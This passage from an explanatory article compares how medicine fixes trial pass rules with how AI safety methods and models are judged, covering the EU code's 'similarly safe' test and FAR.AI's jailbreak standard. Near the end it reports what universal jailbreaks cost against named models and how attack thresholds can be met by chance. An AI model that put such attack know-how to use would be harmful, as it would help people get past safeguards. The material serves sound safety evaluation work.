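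- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeats the same training five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This shows how much luck can matter for one metric, but not whether it affects several metrics together.
- *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) measures one kind of intervention on three safety benchmarks. Safety mostly improved, with an exception for one Llama model, but each result comes from a single run.
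- *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) comes closest on the number of metrics. It measures how steering one behaviour changes others, using a list of 67 behaviours. Steering changes a finished model while it runs, however, so the results don't include the luck of training.
- Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, come closest on repetition, with 150 small models from repeated training runs. All the main models received the same safety training, so there is no comparison with and without a method. They did find that a new pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) changes which jailbreaks work much more than a new run of safety training does. Repeating only the safety training would therefore miss much of the luck.

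A proper study would be expensive but feasible with small models. Even with 30 pairs of runs and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73 (calculated here). Until such data exist, teams can use correlations across models to spot metrics that are probably redundant, but not to calculate how often their pass rule would accept a useless method. The Bonferroni version of the partial conjunction test doesn't require an estimate of how the metrics correlate.

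## How pass rules are fixed in medicine and in AI

A drug company must choose a trial's pass rule before seeing the results. It writes the main outcomes, the statistical tests and any correction for multiple testing into the trial's plan, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can object to them. The company can also request a special protocol assessment, in which the agency agrees in writing that the design could support approval if the trial succeeds. AI researchers seldom have to submit their pass rules to a comparable outside review before they see their results.

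### The FDA's three kinds of rule

An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures to judge whether a treatment works. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains what a company should do when a trial has several. Its main categories correspond to familiar pass rules:

| FDA term | What the trial must show | Pass rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-primary endpoints | An effect on every endpoint | All-of-n | None needed |
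| Multiple primary endpoints | An effect on at least one endpoint | Any-of-n | Required |
| Composite endpoint | An effect on one outcome built from several | A rule within each patient | None, because there is only one test |

Trials of Alzheimer's drugs have often used co-primary endpoints, one for memory and thinking and one for daily functioning. A drug that raised memory scores without helping patients live independently would fail. Requiring success on both endpoints lowers the trial's statistical power, as any all-of-n rule does.

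For multiple primary endpoints, the guidance describes several corrections, including the Bonferroni and Holm procedures. Another option is a fixed sequence, in which the company ranks the endpoints in advance and tests each one at the full 5% level, but stops at the first failure. With the five p-values used earlier (0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.090 and 0.400), a company that had ranked the endpoints in that order could claim three effects, one more than under Holm's procedure. If it had put the endpoint with p = 0.090 first, it could claim none. The method protects against false positives only if the company fixes the order before seeing the data, because sorting the p-values afterwards would give the same three effects as an uncorrected count.

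### Composites and their least important part

Heart trials often use a composite endpoint such as "death, heart attack or stroke", which counts a patient as soon as any one of these happens. This is an any-of-n rule applied to each patient. It lets trials enroll fewer patients, because more patients have at least one of these events than have any particular one, but the result may depend mostly on one component.

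The LIFE trial (Dahlöf and colleagues, 2002) compared two blood pressure drugs, losartan and atenolol, in about 9,200 patients with an enlarged heart. Each group had about 4,600 patients:

| Outcome | Losartan | Atenolol | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 508 | 588 | 0.021 |
| Cardiovascular death | 204 | 234 | 0.206 |
| Stroke | 232 | 309 | 0.001 |
| Heart attack | 198 | 188 | 0.491 |

Losartan passes on the composite. Based on the published results for the three components, it also passes an any-of-3 rule with a Bonferroni correction (p = 3 × 0.001 = 0.003). It passes a 2-of-3 rule if a lower event count is enough, but not under a partial conjunction test (p = 2 × 0.206 = 0.41). It fails dominance because heart attacks rose slightly. The FDA approved losartan for reducing the risk of stroke in such patients, which is the claim the components support, and noted that the benefit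 may not extend to Black patients.

Ferreira-González and colleagues (2007) reviewed 114 heart trials with composite endpoints and found that treatments tended to help least with the outcomes that mattered most to patients. The risk of death fell by 8% and the risk of the least important events by 33%. Minor events were also more common. In the typical trial, they affected 8.0% of control patients, while the most serious outcomes affected 3% to 4%.

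Together these figures can make a composite misleading. Suppose 35 of 1,000 control patients die and another 80 have a minor event. The two reductions would prevent about 3 deaths and 26 minor events, lowering the composite by 25%, from 115 to about 86. Nine tenths of that improvement comes from minor events (calculated here from the review's figures). The headline "reduces death or hospital visits by 25%" would be accurate, but readers might think the drug prevents a quarter of deaths. Only 68% of the 114 trials reported complete results for the components, so readers of the others could not fully check for this.

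### ACR20, a k-of-n rule with two mandatory parts

Trials of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis commonly use a rule called ACR20, after the American College of Rheumatology. A patient counts as improved if the number of tender joints and the number of swollen joints both fall by at least 20%, and at least three of five other measures also improve by at least 20%. An invented patient shows how it works:

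| Measure | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender joints | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Swollen joints | 12 | 9 | 25% |
| Pain | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| Patient's overall rating | 50 | 42 | 16% |
| Doctor's overall rating | 50 | 38 | 24% |
| Disability | 1.5 | 1.4 | 7% |
| Inflammation in the blood | 20 | 14 | 30% |

The patient passes because both joint counts, pain, the doctor's rating and inflammation all improve enough. With 10 swollen joints at the end instead of 9, the improvement would be only 17% and the patient would fail, regardless of the other measures. Requiring both joint counts to improve makes ACR20 stricter than a rule that accepts any five of the seven measures. If each measure had an independent 40% chance of improving by 20% without treatment, the 5-of-7 rule would pass 9.6% of patients and ACR20 would pass 5.1%. Under either rule, a patient can pass while their disability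 gets worse.

Felson and colleagues (1995) chose the rule by testing 40 candidate definitions of improvement. They asked rheumatologists to judge real patient cases and dropped the definitions that matched those judgements poorly. They then checked which of the remaining definitions best separated effective drugs from placebos in past trials while passing few placebo patients. Because the trials were of drugs whose effects were already known, a new drug's results could not influence the choice.

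ACR20 also avoids the main statistical problem with k-of-n rules, because a trial applies it to each patient and then compares the share who pass in two groups. In a trial of 89 patients who all took a standard drug (Weinblatt and colleagues, 1999), 71% of those who also received etanercept met ACR20, compared with 27% of those who also received a placebo. Many patients can therefore pass without the new drug. That doesn't create a false positive, because if the drug were useless, about the same share would pass in both groups, and the trial makes only one comparison. A lenient rule makes it somewhat harder to tell the groups apart but leaves the trial's false positive rate at 5%.

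A safety team could do the same with training runs. It would train many models, some with the method and some without, compare each with the same fixed baseline, and test whether the share that pass the 3-of-5 rule differs between the groups. If the method does nothing, both groups should pass at the same rate, even if that rate is 50%. If the true shares were 90% with the method and 50% without, about 20 runs per group would give an 80% chance of a significant result (calculated here). That many runs would be feasible for small models but expensive for large ones.

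### Outcomes that change after registration

Registering a rule has little value if nobody compares the published paper with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals against their protocols or registry entries. All five journals had endorsed guidelines on reporting outcomes correctly. On average, trials correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes they had specified, and added 5.4 new outcomes without saying they were new.

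The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction and wrote to the journal about each. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Some editors misunderstood the guidelines their own journals had endorsed.

Researchers can have good reasons to change a trial's outcome, so these discrepancies don't prove that they were hiding bad results. The guidelines allow a change if the paper declares and explains it. But without a declaration, readers can't distinguish a planned success from one that researchers picked from many outcomes. FDA reviewers are better able to tell because they can analyse the trial's data against the plan themselves.

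### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

AI research has had less time to develop such rules, and its benchmarks often lack even basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences. Only 16.0%, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest could only count a higher number as better, and by that standard a useless method passes a 3-of-5 rule half the time.

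Bean and colleagues found that about 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the concept being measured as a composite of several abilities. They recommend measuring each component separately, but accept combining measures of the same concept when no single one is adequate. Nearly half of the definitions were contested, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept that alignment benchmarks often target without an agreed definition.

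The review is limited as evidence about safety methods because it covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not papers that use them to show that a method works, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. Reviewers agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.52) on the 46 papers that two people reviewed, so the percentages are approximate. But disagreement between reviewers alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 16% to 84%.

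*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 benchmarks discussed earlier, found a problem much like the one with heart trials. Most of the benchmarks can't show whether a method prevented serious harms or only minor ones, because only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Of those 36, only 14 justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on the researchers' own judgement, use labels from a language model, or give no reason. The review also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks test only known risks, and just 72 state which risks they leave out.

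Even benchmarks that use the same name for a metric may not measure the same thing. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and how they calculate their metrics. Three of them report a "safety score". One requires a model not to leak forbidden information, another averages several aspects of personalised safety with equal weights, and the third is a weighted score for medical safety. Single headline scores follow several different rules:

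- Some give every part equal weight, while others give more weight to certain subjects or to harder items.
- Some are lexicographic, which means that the most important metric decides and the others only break ties.
- Some have an integrity gate, so that a model's result doesn't count if the model cheated.

A lexicographic rule that put refusals of harmful requests first would pass the invented method from the first section, because those refusals rose from 80% to 90%. The method would pass no matter how many harmless requests its model refused. An integrity gate works like a floor.

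Solanke also shows how one measurement can produce several metrics. The NESSiE benchmark gives a model paired cases, one where it should withhold information and one where it should provide it. It reports how often the model is safe, helpful, and both. The third figure is an all-of-2 rule for each pair, which a model that always refuses would fail. If a model is safe in 90% of pairs and helpful in 90%, it could be both in anything from 80% to 90% of them, so the joint rate adds information. But a paper that reported improvement on "three of three metrics" would be counting the same answers more than once. The catalogue shows that such overlaps and clashes of names occur, but doesn't count how often.

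AI developers have begun to publish advice, such as Anthropic's recommendation to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal together. A team that follows it still has to decide how many needless refusals it will accept for each harmful answer it prevents.

### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

One of the few AI pass rules with legal consequences is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, which covers systemic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

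A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, separately for each systemic risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a "negligible margin of error".
- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

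The conditions appear in two copies of the text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Institute's copy also specifies that the benchmarks measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. So the second condition is an all-of-n rule where lower scores are better, on the theory that a less capable model can do less harm. The one exception is that signatories may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

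The benchmark condition does not test whether the model's safeguards work. A model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards would also meet it. Only the third condition would keep that model from getting the status, and only if the company knew about the weakness. Independent evaluators might have found the weakness, but the status exempts the model from their evaluation, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.

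### How strict is "negligible"?

The code gives no figure for the margin of error, and different interpretations lead to very different error rates. Suppose a company tests a new model and a reference model on five benchmarks of 500 questions each, and the reference model scores 60% on each. The standard error of the difference between the models' scores on each benchmark is about 3.1 points. The table compares a new model whose true abilities are identical to the reference model's with one that is 5 points stronger on a single benchmark, perhaps the one about biological weapons. The figures are calculated here and assume that errors on the five benchmarks are independent.

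| Reading of the rule | Identical model passes | Stronger model passes |
|---|---|---|
| No score may be higher at all | 3% | 0.3% |
| No score may be significantly higher | 77% | 41% |
| Each test must rule out an increase of 2 points or more | 0.01% | Almost never |

The second reading is dangerous because a weak test makes it easier to pass, as with "no significant loss". The stronger model passes two times in five, and would pass more often with fewer questions. The third reading is a non-inferiority test with the direction reversed. It rejects the stronger model, but unless the benchmarks are very large, it also rejects nearly every identical one. With 20,000 questions on each benchmark, the identical model would pass 96% of the time. The code calls for "light-weight" benchmarks, which are unlikely to be that long, though using the same questions for both models would reduce the number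 needed.

Other parts of the text support a strict reading. Signatories must allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", and the code lists large samples and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. Strictness is also the better choice because wrongly rejecting a harmless model only means that the company has to carry out the full assessment, whereas wrongly passing a more dangerous one may let it reach the public without any outside evaluation.

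An all-of-n rule protects against a dangerous increase only if one of the n benchmarks measures it. The company chooses which benchmarks are relevant, and each one it leaves out makes passing easier. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare.

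The code appears to prevent one problem with repeated comparisons, where each version passes when compared with the last, but small losses add up. A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment. Models that skipped parts of the assessment because they were "similarly safe" therefore don't seem to qualify as references for later ones. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

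The Act's rules for such models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). So the Office can now ask a company how it interpreted "negligible".

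### FAR.AI's minimal standard

The EU rule compares capabilities, but there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from GovAI. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, proposed a common minimum. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that lists popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. Under this standard, a frontier model should withstand these attacks, all of which other developers already defend against.

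The standard sets a separate minimum for each kind of attack if a model has to withstand all of them. FAR.AI stresses that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure. Failing it is more informative, because it means that someone can break the model with techniques that its competitors already block.

The accompanying leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than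 $14,000.

The definition of a universal jailbreak has a threshold, so chance can decide whether an attack near it qualifies. If a domain has 50 requests, an attack has to succeed on at least 38. An attack with a true success rate of 70% would do so 22% of the time. If testers tried 20 such attacks with independent results, at least one would qualify 99% of the time, although none was truly universal (calculated here). Testers can correct for this by retesting each apparent universal jailbreak on new requests.

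Like other all-of-n rules, the standard is more likely to fail an adequate model by chance than to pass a weak one, as long as the test includes the attacks that matter. An attack with a true success rate of 80% would fall short 19% of the time, but five such attacks would all fall short in only about 1 case in 4,000. A weak model would pass mainly because nobody tried an attack that works on it. FAR.AI acknowledges that it tested a representative set of attacks rather than every possible one, and it expects skilled attackers to find many more.

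A search that finds no universal attack can still put an upper limit on the risk. If testers draw 3,000 attacks at random from a toolkit and none is universal, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of the toolkit's attacks are. Even at that limit, an attacker using the same toolkit would need to try about 1,000 attacks on average to find one. The cost of those attempts is the least an attacker should expect to pay, but only with that toolkit.

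The threshold also does not count attacks that succeed on up to three quarters of requests. An attack that works 70% of the time is very useful to someone who needs only a few answers, so a model can meet this criterion and still be easy to misuse. A developer worried about the most dangerous requests would need a much stricter limit for them.

### Where the medical comparison breaks down

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, but no regulator approves a safety method before researchers publish a paper about it. The EU's AI Office supervises models rather than safety methods. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request changes. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that this leaves a gap, because companies don't have to disclose their choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation,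 or when to stop testing. A pass rule is one such choice. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring particular ones.

The EU code covers part of this gap. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and give the AI Office that information if it asks. But signing is voluntary, the public doesn't see the records, and the code doesn't apply to a university group that claims to have a better training method. Only reviewers, journals and other researchers can check such a group's rule, and *COMPare* found that leading medical journals did this badly.

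A second difference is that a drug stays the same after its trial, while AI models change every few months. The result of a trial that takes years remains useful because future patients will take the same molecule. A safety method that worked on one model may fail on the next, so a single approval would soon be out of date. A pass rule can last much longer than an approval. Researchers have applied ACR20 to many arthritis drugs since 1995, and an AI team could likewise keep its metrics and margins fixed and rerun the tests on each new model.

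Even with a fixed pass rule, an AI benchmark would need new questions, because a developer can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Patients can't train for a count of their swollen joints. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some test items private.

AI tests are also much cheaper to repeat than clinical trials, which makes it easier both to search for a favourable result and to check one. The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, it passes both only 0.06% of the time. A safety team could get similar protection by repeating its registered test with new questions and new training runs. Repetition gives less protection when the pass rule is lenient. A useless method that passes 3-of-5 on raw scores half the time would pass twice in a row a quarter of the time.

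The FDA normally judges whether a drug works and then weighs its benefits against its side effects. It has no fixed formula for every such trade-off, and considers how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. A cancer patient may accept side effects that would be unacceptable in a cold remedy. An AI developer could follow the same two steps by first testing whether a method reduces harmful answers and then explaining publicly why the needless refusals it causes are acceptable for a particular product.
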